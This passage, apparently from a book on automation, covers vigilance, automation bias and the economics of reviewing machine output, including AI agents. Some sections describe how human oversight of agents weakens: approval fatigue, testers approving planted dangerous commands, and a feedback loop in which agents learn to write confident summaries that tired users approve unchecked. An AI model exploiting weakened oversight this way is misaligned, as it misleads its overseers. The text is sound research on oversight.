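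Even a solid effect would not have shown that the late rulings were wrong, because nobody knows which prisoners deserved parole. The judges might have been too generous early in the day. If the original interpretation is right, food and about 40 minutes of rest restored the judges completely, which is a reason to schedule more breaks before considering a machine.

### From operator to monitor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why replacing a tired or unreliable operator may not remove the problem. Her argument concerned industrial plants and aircraft.

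Designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate her work. They leave her whatever they can't automate, as under the left-over rule, and she must also check that the machine is working and take over if it isn't. She needs skills that she now seldom practises and an understanding of what the plant has been doing to take over, and she has to watch to know when to do so. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's experiments as showing that even a highly motivated person can't attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

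Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if they chose a computer because it decides faster and weighs more information than the operator can, she cannot reliably check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge ended with the irony that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

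The half-hour limit is the least certain part of this. Many operators watch several displays and have other things to do. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by the psychologist Jack Adams and his associates in which people monitored 6 to 36 signal sources. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Other researchers found that after several hundred practice trials, some detection tasks became automatic and performance on them held steady.

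A defender of automation also has a good answer to the problem of the alarm. If a machine fails once in 1,000 days and an independent alarm misses one failure in 1,000, a failure will go undetected about once in a million days. A person watching the alarm would add very little protection. But this calculation is only right if the alarm and the machine fail independently and someone acts when the alarm sounds. Knight Capital's staff left the e-mails about the fault unread.

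### When errors are rare

Bainbridge's last irony has a basis in signal detection theory. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't tired. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Suppose the officer in the earlier example, with a $d'$ of 2, wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a missed forgery as no worse than a needless query. If a fraction $p$ of the slips are forged, her best criterion is:

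$$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If half the slips are forged, $c$ is 0 and she catches 84 percent of them. If one in 100 is forged, $c$ rises to about 2.3 and she catches only 10 percent. Out of 10,000 slips, she would then miss 90 of the 100 forgeries and query about five genuine slips. With her old threshold, she would catch 84 forgeries but query nearly 1,600 genuine slips. The stricter threshold is sensible only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a missed forgery is 99 times worse than a needless query, the old threshold is best again.

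Real observers' responses change in the direction the formula predicts. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people rows of six discs and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of such rows varied from 2 to 36 percent. As it rose, people reported a larger fraction of them and raised more false alarms.

Some of what looks like tiredness may be people adjusting their expectations. According to Klein and Feltmate, a 1978 analysis of 30 studies supported the idea that people begin a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the true rate. A rest would not reverse that learning. Expectations also last, so people who first practise with frequent signals later do better than people who practise with rare ones, even when both groups then face the same rate.

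As a machine improves, the person checking it will tend to catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Overall safety can still improve. If a program's mistakes fall from 100 to 10 in every 10,000 cases, and the reviewer goes from catching 10 to catching none, the number that get through drops from 90 to 10. That improvement comes from the program, so the bank should give the reviewer very little credit for it.

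### Approving everything

Some designers try to keep the monitor alert by requiring her to approve every action. She can't drift off as a radar operator can, but she may start to approve without reading. A standard laboratory test, the Sustained Attention to Response Task, has a similar structure. Digits appear one after another, and the participant presses a key for each one except, say, the 3. Everyone can recognise a 3, yet people often press the key anyway. A 2024 study attributed these errors to a bias towards pressing.

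AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out many steps on their own, put their users in much the same position when they keep asking for permission. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call the result "approval fatigue", meaning that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. As they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". They point out that the user has her own work to do as well as supervising the agent, and each request for permission interrupts that work.

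Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as evidence of good work and train on it, a tired user who approves confident summaries without checking them will teach the agent to write more of them. Sceptics reply that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, so the user has to keep track of a plan as it runs.

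Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks in manual mode before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates prove little by themselves, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful reviewer might also approve 97 percent of them. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is more informative, though plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands.

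To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command (approving it did no harm). Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

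Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check it had built, so it stood to benefit if people did badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose. Each met only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

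Reviewers missed about 83 out of 100 dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts, and about 95 after they had seen many. If we take these numbers at face value, fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the failure. Reviewers who had seen few prompts perhaps missed so many because they did not expect anything dangerous or were trying to finish their work. Outside the test, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips prompts altogether.

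### Rest, rotation and shorter shifts

Rest works well against the part of the problem caused by fatigue. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. In another study from that year, which interrupted people after 40 minutes, a longer interruption improved their reaction times more. Feedback also helps, though *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) finds that its benefit depends on the watcher's cognitive ability. Rewards have produced only a brief improvement.

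Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks for people who supervise AI agents, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running work among several people. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output. A reviewer who misses one can stop for a rest, and the planted errors make real ones seem less rare, which should lower her threshold for flagging them.

These measures cost money, but often less than they first seem to. If nobody should watch for more than half an hour at a time, a bank needs two people to cover each post. The two officers could take turns, one checking the program's decisions while the other handles applications herself. Handling applications would also keep up the skill they need for checking. A lone lorry driver at night has nobody to take over, so the case for a machine that watches the road with him is stronger.

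Rest can only restore the reviewer to her starting level. If she refuses 17 of every 100 dangerous commands when she is fresh, no schedule of breaks will raise that to 50. To do better, she would need fewer and more important requests, better information about each one, and some reason to expect that a few of them are bad.

Fatigue is therefore a good reason to automate the watching itself. A detector that compares every radar echo with the background works the same way in the second hour as in the first. Fatigue is a weaker reason to automate varied work with natural pauses, where a break or a change of task may be enough. It can even be a reason not to automate such work if the same person would stay on as a monitor, because she would move from a job that sometimes tired her to one in which attention commonly slips within half an hour. A bank that cites the mistakes in an officer's twentieth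 file of the day as a reason to automate should also measure how well she checks the program's two-hundredth decision.

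## When is a machine cheaper, and how much of the saving remains if a person checks its work?

Most of the bank's customers can wait, so its main reason to replace the loan officer is what she costs. Economists compare a person and a machine by the cost of one finished task. Suppose a machine rents for $k$ an hour and completes $a_m$ tasks in that time, while a worker earns $W$ an hour and completes $a_h$. If their results are equally good, an employer saves money by automating when

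$$\frac{k}{a_m} < \frac{W}{a_h}$$

An officer who earns \$48 an hour and spends forty minutes on each file costs the bank \$32 a file. A program that scores 600 files an hour on a server rented for \$6 an hour costs a penny a file. Speed matters here only because it affects cost. A machine that took two hours over each file would still be cheaper than the officer if it rented for \$1 an hour, since each file would cost \$2. But a bank in a country where officers earn less than \$3 an hour would keep them rather than rent that machine. Such wage differences are one reason firms automate a task in one place and not in another.

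### Fixed costs and scale

If building or adapting the scoring program costs \$200,000 a year, including upkeep, a bank with 150,000 files a year adds \$1.33 to the cost of each one and still saves a great deal. A small lender with 1,000 files a year adds \$200 to each, so it is cheaper to keep using its officer. The break-even point is about 6,250 files a year.

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), a study of visual tasks, Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) describe a small bakery whose five bakers earn \$48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save about \$14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run. The researchers estimated that automation would save money on tasks accounting for only 23 percent of the US wages paid for visual work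 a computer could do. They expected the share to grow if suppliers sold such systems as a service to many firms.

For office work, that has largely happened. Svanberg and her colleagues priced a system trained for one task. A firm can now send many tasks to one general model and pay for each use, because the supplier has already paid for the training, although the bakery would still need cameras.

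Some of the fixed cost has moved to the customer's staff, who have to find the right files and explain what they want. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, who said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also reported spending more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning requests. If the 11 hours don't already account for that work, it cancels more than half the saving. The figures are the workers' own estimates, published by an institute that the AI company Glean sponsors.

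### Automation that barely pays

A machine can be cheaper by a very small margin. If the program and its upkeep cost \$31 a file, the bank would replace officers who earn a total of \$4.8 million a year in order to save \$150,000. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose models of automation are based on the inequality above, call this "so-so" automation. Their examples include self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus.

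In their account, automation reduces the demand for workers by displacing them from the tasks that machines take over, and raises it by making the product cheaper. Customers then buy more of the product, or have more to spend on other things, and firms hire people for the tasks that remain. At \$31 a file, the officers lose as much work as they would at a penny, but the saving is too small to create much demand elsewhere. A machine that saves little can therefore be worse for workers as a group than one that saves a lot.

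Taxes make the problem worse. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argued in 2020 that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software. If \$6 of the officer's \$32 is tax, a program that costs \$29 a file saves the bank \$3, but the country spends \$29 worth of resources to replace \$26 worth of work. Self-checkout tills have a similar hidden cost, because shoppers scan their own goods without pay.

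### Who pays for the mistakes

The inequality assumes results of equal quality. When quality differs, the employer should add the expected cost of errors to each side, but it will usually count only the part it pays.

Suppose the officer wrongly refuses 2 of every 100 applicants and the program wrongly refuses 4. Each wrong refusal costs the bank \$500 in lost profit and the applicant \$4,500, perhaps because she ends up with a more expensive loan. A file costs the bank \$42 with the officer (\$32 in wages and \$10 in expected lost profit) and about \$20 with the program. If we include the applicants' losses, a file costs \$132 with the officer and \$200 with the program. The bank will automate, which will leave it and its applicants together \$68 a file worse off.

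This result depends on the program making more mistakes than the officer. Because the bank ignores the applicants' losses, it would also reject a program that never wrongly refused anyone but cost \$50 a file, even though that program would save \$82 a file overall. So a firm that doesn't bear the cost of errors tends to automate too much where machines are less accurate than people, and too little where they are more accurate but expensive.

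A law could make the bank compensate applicants for wrongful refusals. The bank's costs would then include the applicants' losses, so it could choose between the officer, a better program and a reviewer without a regulator having to know the error rates. But liability works badly when victims never find out that the decision was a mistake, which is probably common among people refused a loan. It also works badly when each victim loses too little to sue, or when a rare disaster would cost more than the firm owns.

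### Adding the reviewer

When a person checks everything, the price of the machine hardly affects the total cost. The clearest figures come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected real pieces of office work from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI model's version with the professional's, without being told which was which. The speed and cost figures come from 220 of these tasks.

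Professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, which cost \$361 at the median wage for each occupation. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, taking about four and a half minutes and costing about 76 cents. But checking the quality of its work took an expert 109 minutes on average, at a cost of \$86.

Patwardhan and her colleagues imagined a professional who tries the model once, reviews the draft, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. Let $M$ be the model's time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time she needs to do the task, and $w$ the chance that the draft is good enough. Her expected time is

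$$E[T] = M + R + (1-w)H$$

She spends $M$ and $R$ every time and $H$ only when she rejects the draft. Experts preferred GPT-5's version 39 percent of the time, a figure that seems to include ties, since The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5 at 38.8 percent for wins and ties together. The expected time is therefore $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360$ minutes, a speed-up of $404/360 \approx 1.12$. The same calculation in money gives about \$307, which makes her work 1.18 times cheaper. Because the model takes only 4.5 of the 360 minutes, an infinitely fast GPT-5 would raise the speed-up only to 1.14.

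Trying the model saves time only if $E[T] < H$, which rearranges to

$$w > \frac{M+R}{H} = \frac{113.5}{404} \approx 28\%$$

Trying the model first saves money only if it produces an acceptable draft more than about 24 percent of the time. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 327 times faster than the professional but produced an acceptable draft only 12.5 percent of the time. A professional who tried it first would have needed about 464 minutes, an hour more than working without it.

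At the other extreme, a flawless model has $w = 1$, and the speed-up is $H/(M+R)$, or about 3.6. If the model also took no time, the speed-up would be $H/R = 404/109 \approx 3.7$. Improving the model further cannot raise the speed-up above this while a person spends 109 minutes on each draft.

| Model | Share of drafts good enough | Times faster, model alone | Times faster with review and redoing | Times cheaper with review and redoing |
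|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Best model in the 2026 update | about 74% | 90 (assumed) | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Flawless model | 100% | 90 (assumed) | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The first four rows combine measurements with the formula. In the fifth, only the 74 percent, which counts wins and ties, comes from the *GDPval* group's 2026 poster. The rest of that row assumes GPT-5's speed and price, the 2025 review time, and a professional who accepts any draft at least as good as her own.

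The assumption about speed may be too generous. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that a newer model won or tied 70.9 percent of comparisons at more than 11 times the speed of the experts and less than 1 percent of their cost. At that speed, the model could take up to 37 minutes on a 404-minute task. If the 74 percent model took that long, the speed-up would be about 1.6 instead of 1.85, but the cost advantage would hardly change. The professional could also do something else while waiting.

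In about a year, better models have roughly doubled the output that a professional who checks everything gets for her money. That is a large gain, but far below the 474-fold saving a firm would see if it compared only the prices. Review also takes a growing share of the remaining time, from 30 percent with GPT-5 to about half at a 74 percent success rate.

### What the formula leaves out

Some omissions make the model look worse than it is. For example, a draft that loses the comparison may still be usable. When Patwardhan and her colleagues asked other experts to grade GPT-5's failures, the experts most often chose "acceptable but subpar" and rated only about 29 percent bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, she would accept about 82 percent of all drafts and work 2.2 times faster than without the model. Accepting subpar drafts might be reasonable for an internal memo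 but a mistake for a court filing.

The baseline also leaves out the time employers often spend checking human work. If a supervisor would spend the same 109 minutes checking anything the professional wrote, the speed-up at 74 percent rises from 1.85 to about 2.1.

Other omissions favour the model. The formula leaves out the time it takes to write the full instructions and reference files that came with the tasks. Half an hour spent explaining the job would use up two-thirds of the 44 minutes that GPT-5 saves. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length.

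Using averages is more of a problem. Models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their success rate fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the professional has to redo more of the long tasks than the average suggests. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and succeed 60 percent of the time, and the other half take 708 minutes and succeed 18 percent of the time. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39 percent, but she now spends about 310 minutes per task redoing work instead of 246. Her total comes to 424 minutes per task, which is slower than working without the model. She can avoid some of this by not trying the model on tasks where it usually fails, if she knows which those are.

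The saving also depends on the reviewer's wage. Patwardhan and her colleagues priced doing and reviewing at the same median wage, but in many offices a junior does the work and a senior checks it. If the reviewer earns twice as much, a review costs \$172, and GPT-5 makes the work more expensive than leaving it to the junior. At 74 percent the work would still be cheaper, but by a factor of 1.35 instead of 2. Babbage argued for buying only the skill each process needs. An office that already does this saves less, because the machine takes over the less skilled, lower-paid part.

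The review time could be too high or too low. Graders had to rank drafts and write down their reasons, which takes longer than a quick approval. But they also had a professional's version to compare with the model's, which a reviewer in a real office would not have.

### When a check pays

The *GDPval* formula treats review as a way to decide whether to redo the work. A firm can also release the machine's output as it is and ask whether checking it first is worth the money. Let $p$ be the chance that an output contains an error, $c$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, $L$ the loss avoided if she does, and $R$ now the cost of the review in money. The check pays when

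$$p \times c \times L > R$$

Suppose the bank loses \$20,000 each time the loan program approves a loan it should have refused. The officer needs five minutes to check an approval, which costs \$4, and she catches half the errors. If one approval in 100 is wrong, each check is worth \$100 and the bank should check them all. If one in 10,000 is wrong, each check is worth \$1 and the bank should stop checking. The break-even error rate is one in 2,500. If she also holds up 5 of every 100 sound loans, at \$20 each, a check costs \$5 in all and the break-even rate rises to one in 2,000.

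A better program therefore weakens the case for reviewing it, and the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more errors when errors are rare, weakens it further. With one wrong approval in 1,000 and an officer who catches half of them, a \$4 check saves \$10 on average. If she catches only a tenth, it saves \$2. The next section covers how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

The same arithmetic applies when an error is fatal, though that is harder to accept. Suppose a program fills prescriptions and makes a deadly mistake once in 100,000 times, and a hospital is willing to spend \$10 million to save a life. If a pharmacist catches every such mistake, her check is worth up to \$100 per prescription. If the program improves until it makes one deadly mistake in 10 million, her check is worth at most \$1. A death is as bad as before, but she now has to check 10 million prescriptions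 to prevent one. At \$4 a check, the hospital would pay \$40 million for each life saved, and it could almost certainly save more people by spending that money elsewhere.

The weak point of this argument is $p$, which is hard to estimate when errors are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a program errs less than once in 10,000 cases, somebody has to check about 30,000 cases and find no errors. For one in 10 million, they have to check about 30 million. Errors may also arrive together, as they did at Knight Capital, whose router would have seemed very reliable based on its average performance over the years before it failed. Checking also shows how often the program is wrong, a benefit the inequality omits. That is a good reason to check some cases even when the expected loss from each one is tiny, but a sample may be enough.

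Errors are not yet that rare when AI models do office work. About 3 percent of GPT-5's failures in *GDPval* were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, which works out to roughly one draft in 55. Even if the reviewer catches only half of these errors, an \$86 review is worthwhile for this reason alone if a catastrophe would cost more than about \$9,400.

The firm will again decide based on its own losses. In the earlier example, a wrong refusal cost the bank \$500 and everyone together \$5,000. If one refusal in 100 is wrong and the officer catches half of those, checking a refusal saves the bank an average of \$2.50 and everyone together \$25. The check costs \$4, so the bank will skip it.

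### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this difference between the cost of producing something and the cost of checking it. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and they expect it to widen. The model sorts work into four zones based on the two costs.

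| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and his co-authors worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms find it profitable to release unchecked work because they keep the savings while the hidden mistakes fall on everyone. They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. Juniors become experts by doing routine work, so if machines do that work, fewer people will learn enough to check it. Experts who write down what they know also help to train their replacements. The paper's remedies include liability rules that make firms pay for rare disasters, and public investment in ways of verifying results.

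The *GDPval* figures partly support the premise. Review time does limit the saving, and the model's price is already negligible beside the cost of that time. But the price per draft rose over that series of models, from about 7 cents for GPT-4o to 76 cents for GPT-5. The economics still improved because more of the drafts were usable. To find one she can use, a professional has to read an average of eight drafts from GPT-4o, 2.6 from GPT-5, and about 1.4 from a model that succeeds 74 percent of the time. The cost of checking per usable result therefore fell by more than 80 percent, with no change in reading speed. It can't fall much further, because she must read at least one draft per result, but verification costs have so far been less rigid than the theory assumes.

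Machines can also do some of the checking. They can run software tests and confirm that accounts balance. Judging ordinary office work is less mechanical, but an automated grader that Patwardhan and her colleagues trained agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time.

Catalini and his co-authors warn that using one machine to check another produces false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. The more those blind spots overlap, the more errors get through. If a program errs once in 100 cases and an independent checker misses a tenth of the errors, one case in 1,000 ends up wrong. If the checker learned from the same data and misses half the errors, one case in 200 ends up wrong, which is five times as many as with the independent checker but half as many as with no check.

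The theory is least convincing where it assumes that work is dangerous if it is too expensive to check. Under the rule for when a check is worth its cost, a firm may skip review for a good reason, because errors are rare or cost little, or for a bad one, because someone else bears the loss. In both cases the work is cheap to automate and too expensive to check. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know each task's error rate and who bears the loss.

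### A firm with more agent hours than human hours

Anthropic's workforce is an early case of very cheap production and expensive human attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied it in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, using staff records, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. AI agents' working hours passed the staff's in March 2026. By August, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every human hour, and 19 in research departments.

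The six-to-one ratio is less dramatic given how the researchers counted hours. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that they assumed a 40-hour week for each person. For agents, they added up the running time of every agent and the helpers it started, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. The ratio falls to four to one if employees work 60 hours a week, which is plausible at a company where one of them described an "eternal pressure" to move fast. An hour of an agent's time is also not equivalent to an hour of a person's.

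In interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software failures, objects that they never discuss whether idle agents matter to the business (2026, in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). His objection seems right as far as cost goes. An employer loses money when a \$48-an-hour officer has nothing to do, but an agent waiting for an answer costs almost nothing. Idle agents are a problem only if the work they could have done was worth the attention needed to start and check it.

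The researchers also estimated how long staff would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. Marketing staff would need 12 hours a week, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, in a week that has 168. Much of the output may not be worth reading, just as a manager doesn't read all her team's e-mails. But the engineers and researchers couldn't check all of it even if the company's rules required them to.

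Employees have responded by spending more time on what the study calls "meta-work", which means building tools to track agents, writing their instructions and reviewing their results. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring, and reached 29 percent in the infrastructure group. Some employees have one agent review another's work or sort other agents' requests. Sorting helps because, as one engineer complained, agents raise trivial requests with the same urgency as serious ones. The median employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, though Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, attributes part of that to the company's growth.

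Output rose as well. Engineers recorded about five times as many changes to the code in May 2026 as in December 2025, and salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals. The researchers found no significant difference between human and AI code in how often someone later deleted or reversed it. Deletion and reversal rates would not reflect a design flaw that nobody has noticed yet. The output of 192 engineers who took up coding agents rose sharply compared with that of 74 who did not, but engineers with bigger projects may have been keener to adopt them.

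Anthropic sells these agents and plans to offer its shares to the public, so it benefits from reports that the agents do a great deal of work. Two of the four researchers are Anthropic economists, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, and they caution that much of what the company does cannot be copied across the economy. The admission that people are struggling to keep up is more credible because it comes from the seller, although saying that the agents are waiting for people also makes the product look good.

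The study is also relevant to the prediction that reviewers will become scarce. Juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires, and managers now look for judgment and autonomy. This fits Catalini and his co-authors' account of how firms stop training future experts, but the data cover less than two years at one company, which could hire experienced people from elsewhere.

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the gain from AI tools shrinks as work gets closer to the customer. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 500,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Diario TI reports that successive generations of AI tools coincided with a 240 percent rise in recorded code changes, an 80 percent rise in projects and a 30 percent rise in published releases. The study matched similar developers but did not assign tools at random, and the three figures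 count different things. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if agents write code quickly while people have to decide what to build and whether it is fit to release.

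## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Whether it pays the bank to have an officer check its loan program depends on how many of the program's mistakes she catches. It also depends on how often she changes a decision that was right. Let $p$ be the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those she puts right, and $s$ the share of right decisions she spoils. Her check raises the number of correct decisions only if

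$$p \times c > (1-p) \times s$$

If the program is wrong on 1 file in 4, she must be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. If it is wrong on 1 file in 100, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The same reviewer, working in the same way, can therefore be useful beside a poor machine and harmful beside a good one. (The inequality treats all mistakes as equally bad. A bank that loses far more from a bad loan than from a needless refusal would weight the two sides.)

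### Students in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite contradictory information in front of them.

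*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed counts for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times over eight short flights. For half the students, a computer announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce 6 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6.

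Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions. They underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent, but still did not check it often enough.

Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the scores were 83.0 and 71.9. The trade press nonetheless took the study as a warning about cockpit design, as in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

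A student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88 out of 100. The students corrected about 5.6 of its 12 mistakes but made about 5 mistakes on events where it was right, so their judgment added less than one correct response in 100. In the inequality, $c$ is about 0.47 and $s$ about 0.056. Their ratio is 8.3, just above the 7.3 that a reviewer needs when the machine is wrong 12 percent of the time. The average can also hide a serious risk, because the students without the aid would have been safer if the unannounced events had been engine fires.

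Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students, all of whom had the aid. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some were told to verify each one. None of these measures reduced either kind of error. The second crew member also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

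Experience does not reliably solve the problem either. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), operators become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so a reviewer's own account of what she checked is weak evidence that she checked it.

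### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In over 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also the arrangement a bank means when it promises that an officer will decide.

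The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' $g$, which corrects for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

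The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and her colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. The table compares two results from that experiment with those of Skitka's students.

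| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight | 84% | 88% (if obeyed every time) | 89% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird experiment, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures. In the hotel review experiment, if people corrected 9 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 reviews, they must also have changed 13 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. The people in the hotel experiment did little better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

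The comparison is demanding because an employer may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better, and picking the winner after seeing the scores gives it the benefit of any luck. An employer who can't tell might sensibly choose a combination of the two, which on average beats people alone. Most of the experiments also took place in laboratories, with tasks the researchers had chosen.

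Newer models have not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results on generative AI alone from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, and its confidence interval (0.18 to 0.52) overlaps the earlier one, so the results don't show that the problem has grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The collection leaves out work that has not passed peer review, so it lags behind the best current models.

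Combinations of a person and an AI did better in studies that gave each a different part of the task. Only 3 experiments in the 2024 collection had fixed the division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to be strong evidence. The 2026 collection has more of these experiments and shows a significant advantage, although the researchers warn that these studies may differ from the others in other ways.

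If this pattern holds, every improvement in the machine moves more decisions into the category where a reviewer with the last word lowers accuracy.

### What radiologists did with a second opinion

Undergraduates and online volunteers have little at stake, so the experiment with professional radiologists is stronger evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the chance of each abnormality added, with the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) added, and with both added. The AI had learned from more than 220,000 X-rays but never saw a clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five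 experienced chest specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of the abnormalities.

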